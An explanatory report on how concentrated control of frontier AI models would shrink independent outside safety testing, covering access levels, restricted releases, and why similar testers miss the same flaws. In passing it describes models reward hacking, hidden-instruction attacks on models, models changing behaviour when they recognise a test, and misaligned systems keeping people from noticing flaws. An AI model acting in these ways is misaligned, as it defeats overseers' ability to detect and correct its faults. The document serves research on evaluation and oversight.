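# Loss of independent external evaluation when one firm or state controls frontier AI

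## What outside evaluation of AI models is, and what concentrated control means

External evaluation is the testing of an AI model, or of its developer's safety practices, by people outside the organisation that controls the model. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of general-purpose systems as those that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can perform many kinds of task. It also finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of such systems, so a developer's own verdict on its model seldom settles whether the model's risks are well managed.

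A trained model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. The firm or state that controls the weights, here called the holder, decides who else may run the model or examine its internal workings, and for how long. An outsider refused by one holder can study another's model if several holders have comparable ones. If no other holder does, the refusal is final unless a law overrides it.

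Much safety testing happens inside the firms. Kumari describes this practice at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outsiders can rerun or review the developer's tests, probe the same safety claims with their own methods, or supply expertise the firm lacks. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) give another reason for outside evaluation in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*. They argue that AI developers, when describing their own products, will face incentives similar to those of tobacco companies, which concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years.

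### What the tests look for

Some evaluations measure a model's capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The tester sets tasks and scores the results, and if the score is high, the developer may have to add safeguards before release.

Other tests look for misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. One common form is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a gap in the scoring without doing the task. Gray Swan, a start-up that compares many firms' models, measured reward hacking across 25 scenarios. It found a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which cites TechCrunch.

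Testers also attack a model's safeguards. Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material for the models to process, and its attacks' probability of success ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an Nvidia model. Some evaluations examine the developer more than the model, checking whether the developer's monitoring would catch a misbehaving system or whether its safety conclusions follow from its evidence. Transluce, a research non-profit, is to search OpenAI's alignment tests for gaps, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

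An alarming result is a test finding that would give outsiders reason to delay, restrict or stop a model if they knew about it. Such a result can lead a developer to withhold a model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model was not good enough at staying within the scope of what users had authorised.

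### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a failure

Here, a model "fails" a test when the test reveals the flaw or dangerous ability the tester was looking for. A failure shows that the flaw or ability exists, while a pass shows only that the tester did not find it with the prompts, setting and time available.

Suppose, for illustration, that one model in five has a hidden flaw, and that a test detects the flaw in half of the models that have it and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. By Bayes' rule, a failure raises the probability of the flaw from 20% to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.008), or about 93%. A pass lowers it to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.792), or about 11%. If the test instead detected 95% of flawed models, a pass would lower the probability to just over 1%. The strength of the evidence from a pass therefore depends largely on how often the test detects the flaw, which is hard to estimate for a flaw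 that nobody has seen yet.

Test results may often be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a model might do a vast range of things, and a developer can tune a product to a fixed test, much as Volkswagen built cars that met emissions standards only while regulators were measuring them. A single-question test also misses whatever emerges over a long conversation, a weakness that Anthropic itself raised in a November 2026 paper, according to Kumari. Models can also change their behaviour when they recognise that they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam says that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

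GPT-6.2 Astra had the best reward-hacking score in Gray Swan's comparison. After its release, the commentator thezvi collected users' reactions in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and warned of reward hacking and a tendency to stray from the assigned task. These are impressions rather than measurements, and they don't contradict the score, because 25 scenarios cover only a small part of what customers do with a model.

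Failed tests can mislead, because a contrived scenario may bring out behaviour that never occurs in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalise from results beyond the specific settings of the test. Passed tests can still be informative. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems, when they game a task, are not doing so for the sake of some long-term goal beyond it.

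### Who the outside testers are

The field is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate reported by NPR. Specialist groups include METR, a non-profit that assesses AI systems and developers' control over them, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI and METR both tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

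Rival developers can also evaluate a model, and they have more computing power than any non-profit and a commercial motive to find faults. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Academics mostly test models after release, through the same paid interface as any customer. Masakhane, an African research community, built a benchmark called Uhura from translated English tests and ran it on OpenAI and Anthropic models this way, partly with free credits from OpenAI.

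Customers and the general public are the most numerous and least systematic testers. Anderljung and colleagues note that users have often been the ones to discover a model's capabilities after release, through clever prompting or by connecting the model to other software. Users can test only what the holder chooses to sell.

### What makes a tester independent

An outside tester is not automatically an independent one. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, set three conditions and treat all of them as necessary:

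1. Evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and conclusions, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the means of testing.
2. They are able to run the tests, and to repeat them.
3. Their institution can keep the work going over time.

In practice, an evaluator may help design tests without running them. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents by an international network of government institutes, Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and its staff are listed as co-authors of the report. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model itself; the lead institute ran Kenya's tasks. Canada has no documented model runs in any of the network's three exercises either, so poverty does not fully explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects.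 Only two reached high independence, and in both the African team controlled the computing, data and funding as well as the design. No project in which the African team controlled only the design rose above partial independence. The sample is small, and Adan and colleagues concede that the result follows partly from the definition of independence, which includes the ability to run tests.

Well-funded evaluators face the same conditions. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to GPT-6 Astra before its release and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. METR accepts no payment from AI companies except free use of their products, but it discloses that this free use and its work with unreleased models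 give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Even embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff, can leave important choices to the developer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that under OpenAI's agreements of November 2026, the company in many cases approves the members of the outside teams and can choose which employees they talk to. The article's publisher is suing OpenAI.

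The kind of access testers get matters as much as how long they have it. Black-box access only lets a tester send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the tester examine the model's internal workings. Adan and colleagues, citing earlier research, say that black-box access alone is not enough to rigorously evaluate many safety-critical properties.

### Four degrees of control

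How much any one holder's refusal matters depends on who else has a comparable model.

When several developers of frontier AI are close rivals, an outside tester can seek access from more than one of them. Each developer's engineers understand these systems well enough to check the others' claims, and customers can compare products.

When one firm is well ahead, outsiders can still test other developers' models, but they learn less and less about the strongest model from those tests. A government has authority over the firm and could order it to give outside testers access.

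If a single state-run project controls frontier AI, outside evaluators in that country, at least, can no longer turn to the government to compel access to the models. The government controls the models itself and can classify the evaluation results.

In a joint international project, several governments share one model. Each partner may insist on sending its own experts to test it, so the model could have several official testers who don't answer to one another. Scientists and citizens outside the partnership might have no access.

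The four cannot be neatly ranked by how concentrated control is, because a joint project concentrates the technology as much as a national one but divides authority over it. "Well ahead" has no agreed threshold, but the length of the lead is a workable measure. If others match the leading model within three months, outsiders can soon study a model of similar strength, though its flaws may differ. If the lead lasts for years, they have to wait that long for a comparable model.

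### How concentrated control is in late 2026

By that measure the three leading firms are close, and the lead has changed hands within a month. The Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines tests of practical, scientific and coding work. In late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then overtook it, and Claude Fable 5.2 retook the lead for Anthropic with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By 17 November GPT-6.2 Astra had moved into second place, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

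Open-weight models, whose weights anyone with the hardware can download and study, are some months behind proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted back from 3 December to the day when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the score of the current best open one. The gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall open-weight leader, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model. The gap also depends on what is measured. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven months for hacking skills. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index to base 60% of it on private test sets or held-out answers, the open-weight deficit grew from 3 points to 12. Private questions are harder to train for, so the older index may have made open models look better than they were, although the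 rebuilt index also contained different tests.

These comparisons cover only publicly available models. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, only to organisations that apply for it. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, though within two weeks it was selling comparable capabilities openly, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* noted. Unreleased models may matter more. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described internal models far more powerful than anything on sale and a debate over whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Outsiders can't check how large that difference is.

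Control of frontier AI by a single firm or state is a hypothetical scenario, but one part of it, restricted access, already exists. When a firm reserves a model for itself or for chosen customers, everyone else has roughly the same access to that model as they would under a monopoly. The case for worrying about the full scenario rests on three claims, each of which could be wrong.

1. Fewer holders means fewer testers. This fails if a lone holder admits many outsiders, or if a law makes it do so.
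2. A dominant holder has reason to suppress bad news. It may also have less reason than a firm in a close race, because a delay would cost it less.
3. Several testers detect misalignment better than one. How much better depends on whether they tend to miss the same things.

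## How the holder of a model determines who can test it

Fewer holders could mean fewer testers because the holder of a model chooses who gets it and when. At first, only the developer's own staff can use a new model. The holder can then offer it to chosen partners, sell access to the public, and publish the weights, or it can stop at any point.

### From the end of training to published weights

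When training ends, only the holder's staff can test the model, unless the holder invites an outside evaluator. Staff can run it without safeguards, retrain it and examine its weights, while outsiders don't know it exists unless someone tells them. Outside tests this early typically use a development checkpoint, a version saved before the model is finished, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) explain in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the model may change so much before release that the results no longer apply to the version customers get.

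Staff may then use the model for work such as writing the company's software. This internal deployment can last for months or continue permanently. Outsiders still need an invitation to test the model, and they may learn that it exists only through an announcement or a leak, as with the unreleased systems that unnamed sources described to Mills. At the start of July, Nardo (2026) wrote in *Model access for third-parties* that the most powerful internal models were not for sale at any price and that, to Nardo's knowledge, almost none of the outside safety groups had them. Employees can lose access too. A commenter on the post thought a company might restrict its best model to a small, possibly secret group of staff.

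A holder that gives selected partners access to a model usually announces the model, so outsiders know it exists. Only the partners can test it, and the holder may have picked them for reasons unrelated to safety testing. They generally have black-box access, sending prompts to the model on the holder's servers, and the holder can end that access.

Once the model is on sale, almost anyone who can pay can test it, including people the holder would never have invited. They still have only black-box access, with the safeguards on. Charnock and colleagues consider this an unreliable way to measure dangerous abilities because safeguards can hide what the model could do without them, and usage limits can keep a tester from collecting enough results to be statistically meaningful. A bad result also comes too late to stop the release.

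Once the holder publishes a model's weights, it can no longer stop outsiders from testing the model. They can study and retrain it, and the holder can't recall the copies. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes between making a model available and making it accessible in practice, which also depends on resources, technical usability and utility. Many testers, for instance, lack the computing infrastructure to run the model. The holder can also withhold the training data and development documents, which Hurel and colleagues count as part of full white-box access. And because open-weight models are some months behind the best proprietary ones, outsiders get the deepest access to the weaker systems.

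### Five sources of the model access gap

The model access gap is the difference between what the holder's staff and outsiders can do with the best existing models. Nardo lists five sources, starting with the one likely to matter most:

1. **Non-release.** The holder keeps its best models to itself, or shares them only with partners such as the military or hardware suppliers.
2. **Delay.** Outsiders get the model eventually, but staff have it months earlier.
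3. **Safeguards.** Outsiders run into refusals and filters that don't bind staff.
4. **Cost and rate limits.** Outsiders can't afford to run the model as heavily as staff do, or the holder caps their use.
5. **Tuning.** Staff can train the model further for a particular kind of task, and outsiders can't.

Nardo estimated a perhaps 10% chance that the Mythos generation would be the last on general sale. A commenter objected that AI companies need new releases to keep their revenue growing. Nardo replied that they might manage for a while through wider use of existing models, private demonstrations to investors or government money. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since put newer models on sale.

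The ranking is for outsiders who want to use AI to speed up their own safety research. Someone studying the model itself would probably rank the sources differently. Nardo expects the lack of tuning to matter little, but another commenter argued that tuning and access to the model's internals matter much more for studying a model than for using it. Tuning helps because, according to Charnock and colleagues, training a model on the tester's own data can bring out harmful behaviour that stays hidden under ordinary prompting, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do.

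Nardo also expected safeguards to matter little, but several commenters disagreed from experience. One said that cyber safeguards had recently been a huge issue for their research on AI control, meaning ways to keep an untrustworthy model from doing damage. A strategy researcher at the research organisation Forethought reported frequent refusals from Claude Fable while reviewing documents. Another user asked Fable about a claim that the human brain is "undertrained" by the standards of AI models, and the system passed the question to an older model. These are anecdotes, and at least one commenter had no trouble with similar work. But when a safeguard blocks an answer, a tester can't tell from it whether the model could have done the task.

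Price looks like a smaller obstacle for a funded group. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If a tester ran 10,000 trials, and the model read a million tokens and wrote 100,000 in each, the input would cost $80,000 and the output $40,000, for a total of $120,000. A specialist evaluator could plausibly raise that sum, but many academic groups could not.

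### Why a fixed delay could cost more as progress speeds up

Nardo guesses that publicly available models will be three to six months behind the best internal ones. The disadvantage to outsiders depends on how fast AI is improving. If some measure of a model's usefulness doubles every three months, outsiders with a three-month delay always have a model half as useful as the best one. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same delay leaves them with a model one-eighth as useful. The relative gap stays constant under steady exponential growth and widens only when the growth rate itself is rising, which Nardo calls superexponential progress.

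Nardo illustrates this with estimates of "uplift", the factor by which an AI model speeds up software research and development. The estimates come from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI progress. Each ratio in the table below is the newest model's uplift divided by the older model's.

| Date in the forecast | Uplift from the best internal model | Uplift from a model three months older | Ratio | Uplift from a model six months older | Ratio |
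|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 (marked uncertain) | 1.4 | 1.5 (marked uncertain) | 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 9 | 3.3 | 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 20 | 9 | 190 |

A three-month delay puts outsiders behind by a factor of 1.4 in the first row and 20 in the last. These numbers come from one forecasting model and depend on its assumption that AI will speed up AI research very sharply within a year. Nardo expects them to overstate the gap, because outsiders will mostly work in fields where AI helps less than in software.

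The delay could also grow. Nardo expects governments to become more involved in release decisions and more capable models to need more vetting, though companies' need for revenue gives them a reason to release sooner.

The argument applies only partly to testing, since uplift doesn't measure how well someone can evaluate a model. But an outsider who has only last quarter's model must guess how far their test results apply to the current one, and that guess becomes less reliable the more the two models differ.

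### What invited evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues reviewed public reports from developers and evaluators and found that even evaluators who are invited to test a model often lack sufficient access to it, information about it or time.

Evaluators mostly had black-box access, and sometimes could also see the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). No outside evaluator appeared to have tried white-box methods on a frontier company's closed model. Companies supplied limited information, and evaluators often couldn't verify it. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results, but this was less useful than the results themselves would have been.

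Apollo Research and UK AISI had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they don't have time to design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. SecureBio had four days to test GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that short testing periods were still common after the review appeared in January 2026.

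Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels so that evaluators and companies can say precisely what a test involved. Each level includes everything in the level above it in the table.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, earlier checkpoints, a version without refusal training, the chain of thought, and filters that the tester can switch off | Main topics in the training data, the standing instructions given to the model, company statements about its own tests, and details of the safeguards | At least 20 business days |
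| AL2 | Tuning on the tester's data, control over how the model picks its words, the probability of each output token, and the filters' responses | Tool and run-time settings, and a detailed description of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | The model's internal activity, tuning towards an objective the tester sets, and direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports, and rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

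AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a significant jump in capability, and AL3 a deployment decision that depends on the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now. They match the levels to three standards of access in the EU code, but they had only public information about current practice, and the code can be read in other ways. Even AL1, the lowest level, requires several times as much testing time as the Sonnet 4.5 testers had.

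Companies have real reasons for caution. An evaluator who can see output probabilities might work out the model's size and parts of its design, and a dishonest one could use a model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, list seven kinds of security risk from outside testing, including theft of the model and access that outlasts the test. Charnock and colleagues reply that technical and legal measures can probably contain these risks. For example, the weights can stay on the developer's servers and testers' accounts can expire automatically. They also suggest non-disclosure agreements, which protect the company's secrets but may limit what the public learns about the test.

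### What evaluators may say about their access

In the discussion under Nardo's post, a METR employee wrote that, to their knowledge, METR had not publicly described its level of access except for models on which it had already published evaluations. Asked whether METR could complain publicly about being refused access, the employee replied "At some point yes", usually in its evaluation report. For an unannounced model, METR would probably wait until release. In the meantime, it would complain to the company about any breach of regulations, and it would tell the government if the lack of access meant it couldn't rule out an imminent catastrophe. The employee called this a guess, since they develop test methods and don't run the evaluations.

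METR has said that OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards. A commenter who was asked about Apollo replied that Apollo did not have access at the time to Fable without the filters on AI research.

Commenters disagreed about whether evaluators should stay quiet about special access. Disclosure could make them a target for hackers, and it could prompt other groups to ask the company for the same treatment. One commenter found the second reason convincing because access depends on companies' goodwill, so outsiders should keep it easy for companies to grant. Another saw no reason for safety groups to make the companies' arguments for them, since a company can easily turn down a request. I think this objection is stronger when one firm is well ahead, because an evaluator who keeps quiet to preserve access then has no other leading developer to turn to.

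### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, which let chosen organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

At launch, Anthropic named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic described the initial group as roughly 50 organisations and added about 150 more from over 15 countries, for a total of about 200.

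None of the eleven named partners is a specialist AI safety evaluator. One of them, Google, is a rival developer, but it received the model for defensive security work. The June announcement mentions safety testers only as one of the groups Anthropic would prioritise in later expansions. Nardo thinks even an outside safety group with the best security would not have qualified, because Anthropic was choosing organisations with critical infrastructure. Evaluators may still have tested the model under separate agreements with Anthropic, so the partner list doesn't show how many did.

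By June the partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity security flaws, and Fortune reported that they could share what they learned with the wider industry. But the flaws were in the partners' own software and open-source code, not in the model. A bank that scans its own code with Mythos Preview learns something about the model's hacking skill but very little about whether the model has aims its developers didn't intend. The June announcement contains no terms for publishing results about the model's behaviour.

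Anthropic also restricted the successor, Mythos 5, which it released in June. A US export-control order soon made the model temporarily unavailable. By November, vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists could use the current version, Mythos 5.2, through Anthropic's verification programmes, but neither category is designed for people who look for misalignment.

### How ENISA got access

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited much longer for Anthropic's model than for OpenAI's. It was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA got Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. It got access to Mythos five months after the April announcement and more than three months after Anthropic agreed to this in principle.

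In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access to the model. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. On 2 August the EU gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the European Commission said it would seek access to models if necessary. The Commission hasn't said whether any of this changed Anthropic's decision, so the case is weak evidence that legal pressure secures access.

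Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration of Mythos ENISA received. The Next Web notes that Anthropic had separately released Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards, and that different versions can produce different results. Unless they know which configuration ENISA received, outsiders can't tell how far its findings apply to the models that Anthropic's other partners use.

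### Why participants outnumber independent testers

An evaluation can list many participants even if only a few of them tested a model. Adan and colleagues coded what each of ten government bodies did in the three joint exercises that the international network of AI safety institutes had published by October 2026, with one record for each member in each exercise, 29 in all. Only 13 of those records show the member running a model: three of ten in the November 2024 pilot, four of ten in the February 2025 exercise and six of nine in the July 2025 exercise.

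The pilot's report names only its three leading institutes, so the other seven may have done work it doesn't mention. Without the pilot, the count is ten of 19. The later reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

The institutes that ran models did not all run the same tests. In a February 2025 exercise with ten participants, Singapore ran the main language tests in ten languages. Japan and Australia also ran independent tests, though Australia's covered only Mandarin Chinese. The UK ran the cybersecurity tests. Each language therefore had at most three documented testers, and cybersecurity had one.

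Participants can also share a source of error. Singapore built the metrics calculator and wrote the annotation guide for the language tests. The automated scorer disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese results and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. An institute that used the scorer without human review would have repeated its mistakes.

The pilot and the February language tests had few testers because of how the network divided the work, and perhaps because some institutes lacked resources. Both used open-weight models, so holders refusing access can't explain the small number. Publishing weights allows many independent tests but doesn't ensure that anyone runs them.

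### Counting possible testers

The table below uses invented numbers to compare the four degrees of control. It assumes 24 possible outside testers, made up of 20 private evaluators and one government institute in each of four countries. The leading model is used only internally, so nobody can test it as a customer. In the joint project, three of the four governments are partners, and each has secured the right to have its own institute test the model.

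If the holder allows outside testing, concentration hardly reduces the number of possible testers. The only loss is a state project's own institute, which no longer counts as an outsider. Concentration matters more when the holder refuses. If the holder has close rivals, all 24 testers can ask one of them for access instead, and in a joint project the three partner institutes can still test the model.

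| Degree of control | Testers of the leading model if the holder refuses all outsiders | Testers who could seek a comparable model instead | Testers if the holder admits everyone | Who could overturn a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three close rivals | 0 | 24 | 24 | The holder's government |
| One firm well ahead | 0 | 0 | 24 | The holder's government |
| One state project | 0 | 0 | 23 | Only the state itself |
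| Joint project of three states | 3 | 0 | 24 | The partner governments together |

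## How several independent testers detect what one misses

A firm or state that turns outside testers away does harm only if they would have found something its own staff missed. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that they would. He defines AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He predicts that the leaders of the first project to build one will try to keep it secret while they use it to create more powerful systems. Only a few dozen people would then check whether the system is aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which of those people's concerns to dismiss.

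Kokotajlo cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Some of its physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, so they did calculations, argued for a while and concluded it was safe. He expects an AGI project to settle equally serious questions with fewer calculations and more speculation. Some alignment failures would also lead the system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. He thinks a hurried project would produce at least a few of these, and that a single one could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than its makers.

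Kokotajlo wants companies to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. He also wants them to publish a safety case, a document that explains why they believe the system doesn't endanger the public. He estimates that such measures would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into the search for misalignment. He isn't confident in these proposals, and he accepts that openness would help some bad actors. He used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race between developers.

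His multiple is a guess, and it measures effort rather than results. Ten times as many people won't find ten times as many flaws if they all overlook the same ones.

### If testers miss flaws independently

Suppose that each of k testers finds a given flaw with probability p, and that their results are statistically independent. All of them miss the flaw with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.3, the chance that at least one tester finds the flaw is 30% with one tester, 51% with two, 83% with five and 97% with ten.

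On these assumptions, the first few testers matter most. Going from one tester to five raises the chance of detection by 53 percentage points, while going from five to ten raises it by only 14. Kokotajlo's larger multiples would help little in finding a flaw like this one, but they could help a great deal with a flaw that people find mainly by luck. If each tester has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding such a flaw, 100 testers find it about 10% of the time and 10,000 testers almost always do.

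Giving a tester more resources can also reveal more, because they affect p, its chance of detecting a problem. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test of hacking skills in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the larger budget. A single well-funded tester may measure what a model can do better than several poorly funded ones.

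The formula's weak point is the assumption of independence, which software engineers had reason to examine decades ago.

### Why similar testers miss the same flaws

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped that the versions would fail independently, which would make simultaneous failures very rare. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why failures may not be independent even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, and the versions tend to fail together on the hard ones. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent only if practically every input is equally difficult.

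Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to repeated attempts to find the faults in one program, which is closer to testing an AI model. Let m be the probability that one tester misses a given flaw. If k similar testers work separately, they all miss that flaw with probability m^k. For a flaw picked at random, the probability that they all miss it is the average of m^k over all flaws. Someone who assumed independence would average m first and raise the result to the power k. That figure is too low unless every flaw has the same m or there is only one tester. With two testers, the error equals the variance of m.

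Suppose half of all flaws are easy to find, with a miss rate of 0.2 per tester, and half are hard, with a miss rate of 0.9. The average miss rate is 0.55. The chance that four testers all miss a flaw is (0.2^4 + 0.9^4) / 2, or 33%. If their misses were independent, it would be 0.55^4, or 9%.

| Number of similar testers | Probability that all miss | Probability if their misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
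| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 42.5% | 30% |
| 4 | 33% | 9% |
| 10 | 17% | 0.3% |

The gap arises because a miss is evidence that the flaw is hard to find. Before any testing, a flaw in this example is equally likely to be easy or hard to find, and a tester has a 55% chance of missing it. If one tester misses it, the probability that it is hard rises to 82%, and the chance that a second tester will miss it rises to 77%. If four testers miss it, it is almost certainly hard, and a fifth tester of the same kind has only about a 10% chance of finding it.

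A developer's own safety staff are probably alike in this way, because they share tools, test sets and assumptions about how their model works. Hiring more of them would help less than the simple formula implies.

### An experiment with 27 programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail together. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases. They checked the answers against a reference program that had been tested on several million cases.

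Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles themselves, which goes wrong once the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared faults appeared at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which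 parts of the problem had been hardest.

Testers at different institutions could share blind spots even if they never talk to each other. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the conditions under which teams work would do little to prevent correlated failures.

The experiment used one fairly small program, and 21 of the programmers had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. Some of the method's supporters attacked the study anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), found clear evidence that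 several versions are more reliable than one, but no agreement about how much more. Writing a program also differs from looking for flaws in an AI model, so there is no reason to expect the same factor of ten among AI testers.

### Testers who work in different ways

A second tester adds more if they are good at finding what the first tends to miss. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that use different methods, so that what is hard for one team may be easy for another. If tester A misses a flaw with probability a, and tester B misses it with probability b, both miss it with probability a × b. Averaged over all flaws, this equals the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of a and b. The covariance is positive when both testers struggle with the same flaws, so both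 miss more flaws than independent testers would, and negative when each is strong where the other is weak, so both miss fewer.

In the example with easy and hard flaws, two similar testers both miss a flaw 42.5% of the time. If B's strengths are instead the reverse of A's, B misses the flaws that are hard for A only 20% of the time and the ones that are easy for A 90% of the time. Each flaw is then easy for one tester and hard for the other, so both miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. It would take about ten testers of A's kind to do as well. Four testers, two of each kind, all miss a flaw only 3% of the time, compared with 33% for four of the same kind.

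Such an exact reversal simplifies the arithmetic but is unlikely in practice. Littlewood and colleagues admit that programs written by separate teams to do the same job may rarely fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. They find such a gain more plausible in fault detection, where people can choose methods that target different faults. They also caution against judging a method by the number of faults it finds, because a method that is very good at finding small faults may be poor at finding the ones that cause most failures.

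Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, count methodological diversity among the main benefits of outside assessment. Outside testers provide it only if their methods differ, and whoever controls the model can influence whether they do. OpenAI, for example, sends evaluators guidance on how to get the strongest performance out of its models, and asks those who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its coding agent. Both practices probably make the tests better and easier to compare. They may also make the testers' methods more alike, though the baseline request doesn't prevent evaluators from adding their own tests.

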